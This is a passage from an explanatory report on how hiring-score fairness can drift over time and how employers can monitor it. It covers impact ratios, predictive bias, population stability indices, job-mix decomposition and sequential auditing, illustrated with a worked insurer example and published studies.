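When the cutoff is low, most people in both groups clear it, so a 3-point gap rarely matters. When it is high, only the top scorers in each group pass, and the number of people at each score falls so quickly in that range that a 3-point disadvantage reduces the number of women who pass by more than a third. If a rival call centre opened nearby and hired away the strongest candidates, the insurer's ratio could drop from 0.90 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the gap between women's and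 men's scores had not widened.

A change in the number of vacancies has the same effect if the employer moves the cutoff to match. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them women, and the averages stay at 75 and 72. A cutoff of 65 lets about 800 through. If a hiring freeze leaves room for only 440, the insurer has to raise the cutoff to 75, and the ratio falls to 0.76. In this example, the ratio drops below 0.8 once fewer than about 60% of the men pass.

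Different measures of the same gap can also move in opposite directions, so an employer that could choose its measure after seeing the results could nearly always report progress. Between the last two rows of the table, the difference in pass rates halves while the impact ratio gets worse. The ratio of rejection rates falls across the table, with the insurer rejecting women about 1.5 times as often as men in the top row but only 1.07 times as often in the bottom row.

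None of this is evidence that the score has become less accurate for women. The 3-point gap existed at launch, whether or not it reflected a real difference in performance. But fewer women now get through, and under the Uniform Guidelines an employer whose ratio used to be safe would need evidence that the score is valid.

### When more people in one group could do the job

The gap itself can also change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens when the share of people who would perform well changes by different amounts in different groups. They assume that good performers in each group look the same to the model as before, and that poor performers do too. Only the proportions change. If p is the share of good performers in a group, a the share of them who pass and b the share of poor performers who pass, then

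pass rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the insurer's score passes 80% of good performers and 30% of poor ones, whatever their sex. At launch half of the men and half of the women would perform well, so 55% of each group passes. Then a nearby firm lays off experienced staff, most of them men, while another recruits many of the best women. The share of good performers rises to 70% among male applicants and falls to 40% among female applicants. Now 65% of men and 50% of women pass, and the impact ratio is 0.77.

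Men and women who would perform well still have an 80% chance of passing. At launch, 73% of both the men and the women who passed would have performed well, but now the figure is 86% for men and 64% for women. The score therefore under-predicts men's performance and over-predicts women's, so the unchanged model now has adverse impact against women and a predictive bias in their favour.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with equal pass rates before such a change will almost never have equal rates after it. In the insurer's case, the rates would stay equal only if the share of good performers rose or fell by the same number of percentage points in both groups. In their simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points while the gap in pass rates grew from nearly zero to more than 20. They built the simulated changes to fit their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra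 but don't show how often labour markets change this way.

The assumption may well fail in hiring. If the women who now apply have less experience, and the score measures experience fully, their scores will drop in line with their performance. Pass rates will diverge, but the score will still predict accurately for both sexes. Predictive bias appears when the score captures only part of the difference between the groups, which is likely for any score with a validity of 0.30.

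Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new proportions from recent applicants and then setting a separate cutoff for each group. US employers can't use this method because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex. In one simulation, the method reduced the gap in pass rates from 11 points to 2 but also raised the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15.

### When groups apply for different jobs

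Suppose the insurer uses its score for two jobs. In every group, 60% of applicants pass for the call-centre job and 20% pass for a job assessing claims. If men and women both split their applications equally between the two jobs, 40% of each group passes overall and the impact ratio is 1.0. Then a recruitment campaign attracts women to the claims job, which now receives 75% of their applications. Women's overall pass rate falls to 30% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%) and the impact ratio falls to 0.75, even though men and women still pass at the same rate within each job.

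The reverse is more worrying, because an overall ratio of 1.0 can hide a gap in every job:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Claims job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 600 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but most of them apply for the one that is easier to get. If women split their applications equally the next year, the overall ratio would fall to 0.75, and the insurer might look for a recent fault. A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions at a vendor whose overall ratios all exceeded 0.8.

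Comparing groups job by job is usually better, but it assumes that applicants chose where to apply. If a job platform shows women fewer of the vacancies that are easy to get, the hiring process has shaped which jobs they apply for. The overall ratio would then reflect a harm that the job-by-job ratios miss.

An employer can estimate in advance how sensitive its figures are to the mix. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes a way to simulate a change in the proportions of two groups without retraining the model, by giving people in one group more weight in the test data and people in the other less. The insurer could do the same with jobs. If it counted each woman's call-centre application as half an application and each claims application as one and a half, it would see the ratio of 0.75 before the campaign began. However, reweighting can't show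 how the model will treat kinds of applicants who barely appear in the data, because it only changes how much the existing applicants count.

### People whose experience was rare in the training data

A model can under-predict the ratings of people with an unusual background even if its developer was careful. Suppose the vendor trained the insurer's model on 2,000 employees, of whom 10 held a customer-service diploma from abroad. The diploma is worth 0.15 points on the supervisors' five-point scale. With only 10 holders, chance could easily shift their average rating by 0.25 points, so a model that estimated the diploma's value directly from their ratings would often be badly wrong.

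To avoid this, many models pull estimates based on few cases towards zero. One common method has the same effect as adding, for example, 40 imaginary diploma holders who had no advantage. With 10 real holders, the model then estimates the diploma's value at 0.03 (0.15 × 10/50) and under-predicts each holder's rating by 0.12. With 400 real holders, it would have estimated 0.136, an error of only 0.014.

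At the insurer, 10 points of score correspond to 0.24 points of rating, so this error takes 5 points off each diploma holder's score. Someone who should get 68 gets 63 and misses the cutoff. If the holders' scores should average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then 69% should pass, but only 50% do. Their impact ratio is 0.72 compared with equally able applicants without the diploma.

Nobody would have noticed this error at launch, when it affected one person in 200. If the insurer starts recruiting among recent immigrants and one applicant in five holds such a diploma, the same error causes both adverse impact and predictive bias against a large group. Rarity doesn't always hurt applicants, though. If the diploma had been a sign of worse performance, the model would have underestimated that too and scored its holders too high.

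Bias can also appear when a vendor sells the model to a new customer. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a system trained on one company's data may show bias at another company with a different applicant pool.

### Why a group can stay underestimated

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested how much a résumé model's selections depend on the applicants it was trained on. They used applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A standard model, trained on people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, predicted whether each later applicant would get and accept an offer if interviewed. Using these predictions to choose whom to interview would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4% to 4.2%.

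Li and colleagues' alternative model added a bonus of 1.96 times the uncertainty in each estimate. Suppose it estimates one applicant's chance of a successful hire at 25%, give or take 1 point, and another's at 20%, give or take 5 points. With the bonus, the totals are about 27% and 30%, so the second applicant gets the interview. This model raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from its inputs, the share was still 14%.

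The applicants chosen by the alternative model were not much less likely to be hired. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 27% of the people the alternative model picked for interview, compared with 32% for the standard model and 10% for the firm's own recruiters. So the standard model was passing over many Black and Hispanic applicants whom the firm would have hired. However, these estimates are based on the firm's own hiring decisions. Too few people in the data had performance ratings to show reliably whether those applicants would also have done better in the job than their scores implied.

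Li and colleagues also ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved during 2018, until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The alternative model soon favoured them. The standard model took much longer, even though it was retrained after every 100 applicants, because it selected few Black applicants and so few of their successes entered its training data. A fixed model would never have adjusted to the improvement.

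### Under-prediction or a real difference in performance?

A group's low average score does not show which of the two is happening. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, set out the usual test, which dates from 1968. The analyst fits

rating = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG

where S is the score and G is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, one prediction line fits everybody and the score has no predictive bias. If b₃ differs from zero, the line is steeper or flatter for the group. To find out whether a shared line would under-predict or over-predict the group on average, the analyst drops the last term and looks at the sign of b₂. A positive value means under-prediction.

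Suppose the average rating of applicants without the foreign diploma is 2.0 + 0.024 × score. These applicants have an average score of 70 and an average rating of 3.68, while diploma holders have an average score of 65. If the holders' average rating is 3.56, the same equation fits them, and their lower scores reflect a real difference in performance. If their average rating is 3.68, they perform as well as the others despite their lower scores, and the score under-predicts their ratings by 0.12, which is the value of b₂.

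To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12, the test needs more than 600 rated employees with the diploma and as many without it. If 20 of the insurer's 100 hires a year held the diploma, collecting that many would take the insurer over 30 years, so in practice only a large vendor could run the test. The test also relies on fair ratings, because if supervisors rated diploma holders 0.12 too low, it would miss the under-prediction.

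Until enough ratings exist, a psychologist could compare what the diploma covers with what the job requires. That wouldn't measure the error, but it could show that giving the diploma almost no credit makes little sense.

Zhang and colleagues report that studies more often find over-prediction than under-prediction of racial minorities' performance, so an employer shouldn't assume that the error runs against the smaller group. They also report that differences in the level of the line are more common than differences in its slope. Noise in the score may explain part of this. When two groups really differ and the score measures the difference imperfectly, people from the two groups with the same score will still differ a little on average, in the same direction as their groups. But much of that research concerns tests of mental ability, which may be a poor guide to how a machine-learned model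 treats a credential that appeared ten times in its training data. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, also stress that predictive bias comes in several types, so the usual finding can't replace a check of the score in question.

Some vendors try to prevent gaps by training a model to pass groups at similar rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that this almost always creates predictive bias, unless the ordinary model already met the target. The model can't use an applicant's race, so it in effect infers race from other characteristics and adjusts the score. This disadvantages minority applicants who resemble the majority on those characteristics, some of whom may be the strongest candidates.

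### How gaps have moved over time

Most research that follows one system for years comes from outside hiring. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where officials fix each home's assessed value for three years while market prices keep moving. Officials had long assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive homes, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The bias against cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth before officials changed any assessments.

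The county then introduced a machine-learned valuation model. It halved the bias in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Part of the bias there had already disappeared, and the price boom ended just as the model's new values took effect, which left those values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. Someone who evaluated the model in only one of these places would have credited or blamed it for effects partly caused by the housing market.

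The parallel with hiring is loose because the assessor's values were frozen, whereas a hiring model scores each new applicant. But a bias that can shrink without anyone correcting it can also grow, and Liu sensibly argues for timing audits by changes in the market instead of by the calendar. Existing rules such as New York City's yearly audit don't do this, and Liu reports that Colorado has replaced its 2024 act with one that drops impact assessments from January 2027.

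Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied a case closer to that of an unchanged scoring model. They trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models' accuracy for ten years. The data covered 1.74 million operations, and the share of patients who were women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%.

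Without updates, the accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three models. The gap between Black and White patients widened for pneumonia but stayed stable for readmission. The results again depended on the measure. Even as the accuracy gap between men and women widened, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became about equally reliable for both, but only because they became less reliable for men.

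Davis and colleagues also tested versions they updated whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates. The updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women almost back to its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. An employer therefore can't assume that a retrained model will treat groups more equally just because it predicts better overall. The same changes would be much harder to detect in hiring, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, whereas hospitals learn what happened to nearly every patient.

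Earlier work focused more on definitions and guarantees. Liu credits Davis and colleagues with the term "fairness drift", but *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already defined it in 2022 as a change in performance that differs between groups. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed why equal treatment in the training data doesn't guarantee equal treatment of later applicants. The gap between two groups' average predictions on new data can be as large as the original gap plus the change in each group's average. If the averages differ by 2 points at launch, and the higher one then rises by 5 while the lower one falls by 3, the new gap is 10.

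Jiang and colleagues also designed a training method to keep the gap small under such changes. On census data that they altered to simulate a shift, it reduced the gap from 15.1 points to 0.4, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.8%. Zhang and colleagues' proof also applies to this method, so a vendor that used it in hiring would probably reduce the gap in pass rates but introduce predictive bias.

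### Five years at Barcelona Activa

The most detailed evidence from hiring comes from Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 entries in the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

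When an employer sent in a vacancy, one of the agency's analysts turned the requirements into filters and keywords and used them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then chose a shortlist from the matching profiles, and the employer did the interviewing and hiring. Analysts could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they used or why they left someone out.

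Overall, the results looked equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates differed considerably by type of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
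| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs and worse for the others. The gap also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio just below 0.8, compared with 0.94 among those aged 16 to 25. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either older people never entered the system or someone had removed them from the data. An impact ratio could not have revealed their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

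The mix of jobs was part of the problem. Women's profiles went to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than men's, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Analysts decided on these matches, so the agency can't simply attribute the gap to women's choices. But Galdón-Clavell had no data on skills or experience, which might explain some of the gap.

The audit also reports lower shortlisting rates for candidates from other EU countries (5.8%, against 10.3% for Spanish candidates) and for non-binary candidates (3.5%, against 11.9% for men). Galdón-Clavell rightly treats both findings as tentative. Many records lacked the candidate's origin, the data did not show who spoke Spanish or Catalan well, and there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates.

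The overall equality is also less certain than it seems, because it applies to hires, and Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results after the shortlist. At the shortlisting stage, the overall data showed a gap between men and women even without being split into subgroups. The gap narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points by 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%.

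When rates halve, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is a better guide. The audit's text doesn't give yearly rates for each sex, but we can estimate them because there were about as many women as men. In 2017 analysts would have shortlisted about 21% of men and 15% of women, a ratio of roughly 0.70. In 2022 the rates would have been about 9.7% and 8.4%, a ratio of roughly 0.87, so the relative gap narrowed as well.

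Galdón-Clavell suggests that more applications per vacancy pushed both rates down. Stiffer competition alone would probably have worsened the ratio, as a rising cutoff does when the gap is fixed. If analysts had chosen the top scorers from two bell curves, with the gap that the 2017 rates imply, a fall to 9% would have left a ratio of about 0.64. The comparison is rough because analysts weren't applying a cutoff, but something else must have helped women.

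The records can't show what caused the change. More women may have gone forward for part-time jobs, where there was no gap. Analysts may have changed their habits, or TalentClue may have changed how it ranks profiles. Galdón-Clavell points out that there is no record of retraining or deliberate intervention, but the agency couldn't see how the platform worked, so it might not have known about an update. The audit is therefore good evidence that group outcomes in a hiring system can change a great deal in five years, but very weak evidence that they changed while the model stayed the same.

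Galdón-Clavell concludes that occasional audits are not enough and that employers need continuous evaluation, possibly with help from outside providers. Galdón-Clavell's employer, Eticas.ai, carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion. The figures give it some support, since an audit of shortlisting would probably have found a ratio below 0.8 in 2017 and above 0.8 in 2022. Yearly counts by sex, salary band and working hours would show how much of the improvement came from changes in the mix of jobs.

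## What to compare: applicants, scores and selection rates

The insurer needs years of ratings to find out whether its score has lost validity. As soon as applications arrive, though, it can compare this month's applicants with earlier applicants, this month's scores with earlier scores, and the pass rates of different groups applying for the same job. These comparisons don't predict how well anyone will perform, but they help the insurer decide what to investigate while the ratings accumulate.

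### The baseline

Comparing current applicants with the training sample, the people whose data the developer used to build the model, can reveal kinds of applicants who were rare in that sample, such as holders of a foreign diploma. But a training sample often differs from the applicants from the start. Pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games, trains each model on at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and on random profiles from its own database. An employer that compared its applicants with those employees would probably find a large difference on the first day, which would make later changes hard to detect.

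The validation sample is the group of people on whom the vendor tested whether the score predicts performance. It is the right baseline for checking whether that evidence still applies to current applicants. However, vendors may pool several jobs or employers in one sample, so an employer's applicants may have differed from it from the start.

The last stable period, such as the same months of the previous year, usually covers the same employer and job. It is the best baseline for spotting a sudden fault, but comparing against it misses slow change. If the share of applicants with no relevant experience falls from 50% to 35% over five years, each yearly comparison shows a drop of only three percentage points. The comparison also misses any fault that was already present in the baseline period.

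The insurer could reasonably keep two baselines: the validation sample, which stays fixed, and the same months of last year.

### The population stability index

Banks have monitored credit scores this way for decades, and their usual measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides people into bands, finds the share in each band in the old and new populations, and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

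over all the bands. Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The logarithm gives more weight to a change in a small band, where a few percentage points are a large proportional change.

Suppose the insurer sorts applicants by relevant experience:

| Experience | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index | Old running total | New running total |
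|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.0535 | 50% | 35% |
| Up to two years | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.0077 | 80% | 70% |
| More than two years | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.0405 | 100% | 100% |

The index is about 0.10. If the same change had happened in equal steps over five years, each year-to-year comparison would have given only about 0.004.

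*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and usual thresholds to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. An index below 0.10 means the population is similar enough to need no action. From 0.10 to 0.25 the bank should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. Lewis did not connect these thresholds to a sample size or a particular loss of accuracy, and Potgieter and colleagues call them arbitrary.

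In the insurer's example, the number of experience bands determines whether the result calls for action. The exact value is 0.102, so the insurer should investigate. With only two bands, some experience and none, the same applicants would have given 0.093, and the insurer would not have needed to act.

Chance matters even more. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. The call centre gets 1,000 applicants a year, or about 83 a month. With ten equal bands, its monthly index would average about 0.11 and exceed 0.10 in about half of all months, even with a stable pool. With the three bands in the table, it would exceed 0.10 in fewer than one month in fifty.

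Potgieter and colleagues simulated the same problem at the higher threshold of 0.25. With 50 people, ten equal bands and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. They also object that with 500 people and a real shift of 0.10, the index almost never reached 0.25. This objection is weaker, because at 0.10 Lewis's rule calls only for an investigation.

Their alternative is to decide in advance how large a shift in any band is tolerable, then set thresholds that allow for the number of people and bands. This is better than asking whether anything has changed, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 people in 20 equal bands of 500, they recommend closer monitoring for shifts equivalent to about 15 people per band, and a new model for shifts of about 31. An employer would do better to choose a tolerance based on what would affect its hiring, and keep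 it the same regardless of sample size.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the analyst finds the share of each population at or below each score. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any score. In the insurer's table, this gap is 15 percentage points, in the first row. A gap that size could plausibly be due to chance with 100 applicants in each period, but not with 1,000.

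The test uses raw scores, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of bands. But it only works for values with a natural order. An insurer could use the stability index, but not this test, to check whether more people now apply through referrals, job boards or agencies.

With large samples, the test detects differences too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population had changed. That calculation treats the original 50% as exact. If it also came from a sample of 100,000, the p-value would be about 2.5%, which most analysts would still call significant. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

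Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest two measures that don't grow more sensitive with sample size. The first is an average effect size, which they consider important above 0.1. For the insurer's applicants it is 0.23, more than twice that threshold, while the stability index only just reaches its own threshold. The second is overlap, the share of the two populations that falls in the same bands. It is 85% (35 + 30 + 20), so 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old mix. A manager can understand overlap without knowing statistics, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

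### Harmless changes and harmful ones

The experienced agents from the closed rival would make both measures rise sharply, even if the insurer had no reason to replace the model.

The opposite error, missing a real change in the job, is worse. When a chatbot takes over routine calls, the job changes, but the same kinds of people may keep applying. If they do, measures calculated only from applicants' characteristics can't detect the change.

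Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out in the overall figures. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and 69% of each group passes the cutoff of 65. Then the men's average rises to 73 and the women's falls to 67. The stability index for all applicants stays below 0.01, and the overall pass rate falls only to 68%. But 79% of men and 58% of women now pass, an impact ratio of 0.73.

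Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same problem with a model's inputs. If one characteristic raises the average score and another lowers it, the average may hardly move, so the insurer should check the inputs as well as the total. They also warn that an input can change when the people have not. For example, if a new lender runs a credit check on everyone, a model that counts recent checks will rate every customer as riskier. They set such cases aside as having no real effect on accuracy, but in hiring, a similar change would push people who used to pass below a fixed cutoff.

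*Failing Loudly* (2018) observed that data shift constantly and often harmlessly. To identify harmful shifts sooner, it proposed finding the new cases least like the old ones, getting correct answers for them, and checking the model against those answers. An employer could have experts rate the responses of the 50 applicants least like earlier ones and compare those ratings with the model's scores. This would take days, but it would test whether the scores agree with experts, not whether they predict performance on the job.

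In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and raise an alarm when the estimated errors grow. The method worked on several real datasets. In hiring, though, the second model would have to learn from past employees' ratings, and it would have the least data on the kinds of people who rarely got hired. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) also ignores harmless shifts, but it needs at least some true outcomes, even if they arrive late.

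### Comparing groups' scores

SHL's weekly reports compare scores over time. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) instead compares different groups' scores in the same period, which would have caught the case where men's and women's scores moved in opposite directions. It ranks the members of each group by score, divides each ranking into equal slices, and compares the average scores of matching slices.

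This method can reveal a gap that the impact ratio at a single cutoff misses. Suppose men and women both average 70, but the men's scores have a standard deviation of 12 and the women's 8. At a cutoff of 70, half of each group passes and the impact ratio is 1.00. But the top tenth of men average 91 and the top tenth of women 84, a difference the insurer could find by comparing slices before it changes the cutoff. If it later raises the cutoff to 82, 16% of men and 7% of women will pass, a ratio of 0.42.

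A divergence in groups' scores is a reason to find out which inputs caused it. Ghosh and colleagues treat it as an indication of unfairness, which goes too far because the groups' qualifications may have diverged too.

### The pymetrics study

The best evidence for comparing selection rates job by job comes from Bommasani and colleagues. They studied 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning. Each position's model turned the results into a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, who made up 58% of a position's applicants on average. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, since employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look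 at them.

They calculated impact ratios for all applications together, then for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to the White rate | Positions analysed | With adverse impact | After correction for repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
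| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every racial group had a selection-rate ratio above 0.8 overall, as pymetrics's own researchers had found earlier. But 82 of the 772 positions analysed (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. The overall ratios didn't show this because most positions had no such gap and outweighed the ones that did.

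The gaps in the 82 positions were large, averaging about 29 percentage points. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions, and 11,513 more of them would have been recommended at the rate of the most selected group. The 39,986 applications were 26% of all applications from Black applicants, a much higher share than 10.6%. This may be partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants, so the test tends to pick out large positions.

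Grouping positions by occupation also hid adverse impact in individual positions. For management jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but about 15% of the positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and each of those ratios was based on at most ten positions.

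Bommasani and colleagues combined each position's applications over the whole period and did not test for drift, so a gap may have existed at launch or developed later. The study can't show that a later change in applicants caused a gap, even though Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from its models before release. The researchers also didn't test validity, because they had no measure of performance.

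The study gives strong reason to check each position separately, and the Uniform Guidelines also define adverse impact by position. An employer that relies on a vendor's overall ratio, or on a New York audit that merges several employers' data, could easily miss a gap in its own jobs.

Another finding is that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Forty-two pymetrics models served more than one employer, and applicants' game results carried over for 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone many times. No employer could detect these repeated rejections alone, so a vendor or an outside auditor would have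 to follow applicants across employers.

### Separating job mix from changes within jobs

When a group's overall pass rate changes, an employer can calculate how much of the change came from people applying for different jobs and how much from different pass rates within those jobs. For each job:

- mix part = change in the job's share of the group's applications × average of the old and new pass rates
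- within-job part = change in the job's pass rate × average of the old and new shares

Adding up both parts over all the jobs gives the total change. Suppose women's applications to the insurer change as follows:

| Job | Share of women's applications | Women who pass | Mix part | Within-job part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 50% → 30% | 60% → 50% | −0.20 × 55% = −11 points | −10 points × 0.40 = −4 points |
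| Claims | 50% → 70% | 20% → 20% | +0.20 × 20% = +4 points | 0 |
| Total | | 40% → 29% | −7 points | −4 points |

Women's pass rate fell by 11 points. The shift towards claims jobs, where pass rates are lower, accounted for 7 points, and a lower pass rate in the call centre accounted for 4. An analyst who used only last year's shares and rates would get 8 and 5, a total of 13, which is 2 points too many. Using the average of the two years' shares and rates avoids this error.

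If men's rates and choices stayed the same, the overall impact ratio is now 29/40, or 0.73. The ratio is 0.83 within the call centre and 1.00 within claims, so neither job is below 0.8. The insurer should still investigate the call centre, where women's pass rate fell and men's did not. If men's rate there had also fallen to 50%, the more likely causes would be a weaker pool or a stricter cutoff.

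The calculation depends on choosing the right categories. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) leaves the analyst to decide, from background knowledge, which factors are legitimate for grouping applicants before comparing them. Job title is usually legitimate, but a category such as "applicants the platform ranked highly" is not, because the ranking itself may be biased.

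### How many applicants a comparison needs

If men pass at 50% and women at 40%, the insurer needs about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With 1,000 applicants a year, half of them women, reaching that number takes over nine months. A check on one month's applicants would detect the gap only about 15% of the time, so a month without an alarm is weak evidence that there is no gap.

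Gaps are harder to detect in smaller groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, a full year of data gives about a 47% chance of detecting the same gap. Combining years would raise that chance but delay the answer, and combining jobs can hide the problem. The insurer may have to report the gap with its margin of error and examine the questions on which the group loses points.

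### Checking again and again

Frequent checks bring false alarms. If the insurer tests for a gap every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year even when no gap exists. If it compares three pairs of groups in each of two jobs, it runs 72 tests a year and can expect three or four false alarms.

The pymetrics study had the same problem across positions. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%. This reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. They note that the longer list may still matter in practice, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

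*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for checks over time that an employer can consult after every applicant. For example, an auditor could start with $1 and bet that men pass more often than women. Each round pairs the next man with the next woman. If only the man passes, the auditor's money grows by 20%, and if only the woman passes, it shrinks by 20%. If both or neither pass, it stays the same.

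If the pass rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks the results. If men pass at 50% and women at 40%, the auditor wins in 30% of rounds and loses in 20%, and reaches $20 after about 300 pairs on average. The real method takes longer because it has to estimate the size and direction of the bet from the data.

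Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch without correction sometimes found unfairness sooner, but only with a false alarm rate of about 50% or more. With a strict correction, the repeated tests kept false alarms down when the population was stable, but they usually took longer than betting to find unfairness. The betting method can also detect a lasting gap that appears partway through monitoring, but it may never raise an alarm if the gap closes after a few months.

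Employers rarely need identical pass rates, so they may prefer to test whether a gap exceeds some tolerance. Gaps near the tolerance then take very long to confirm or rule out. By Chugg and colleagues' formula, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a true gap of 12 takes at least 25 times as many applicants to confirm as a gap of 20. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments where an auditor queried a model one case at a time. Audits often ended without a verdict when the gap was near the tolerance. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions could greatly shorten some audits, but helped little in these close cases.

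### Monitoring every decision as it happens

Baumeister and colleagues built a monitor that updates its estimates with each event in a stream of data. The monitor began to raise constant alarms after about 85 time steps for a simulated company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, but raised none for one that hired 50% of both.

To avoid false alarms from the first few applicants, the monitor starts each group with 24 imaginary applicants, half of them hired. If the first three women are rejected, their estimated hiring rate is 44% (12/27) instead of zero. This is sensible, but unlike the betting method, it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. The developers recommend choosing the settings by simulation, using the number of applicants the employer expects.

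A gap of 30 points is also easy to find, and the simulated companies were either unfair from the start or never unfair. A monitor that counts every past decision reacts slowly when a long-running system changes. Suppose 1,000 women have applied and 50% passed, then their pass rate drops to 20% while men's stays at 50%. If the alarm goes off when the gap exceeds 10 points, it won't go off until another 500 women have applied and the overall rate for women has fallen to 40%. A monitor that counted only the latest 200 women would react after about 67 new applicants, but it would raise more false alarms.

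### When applicants don't state their group

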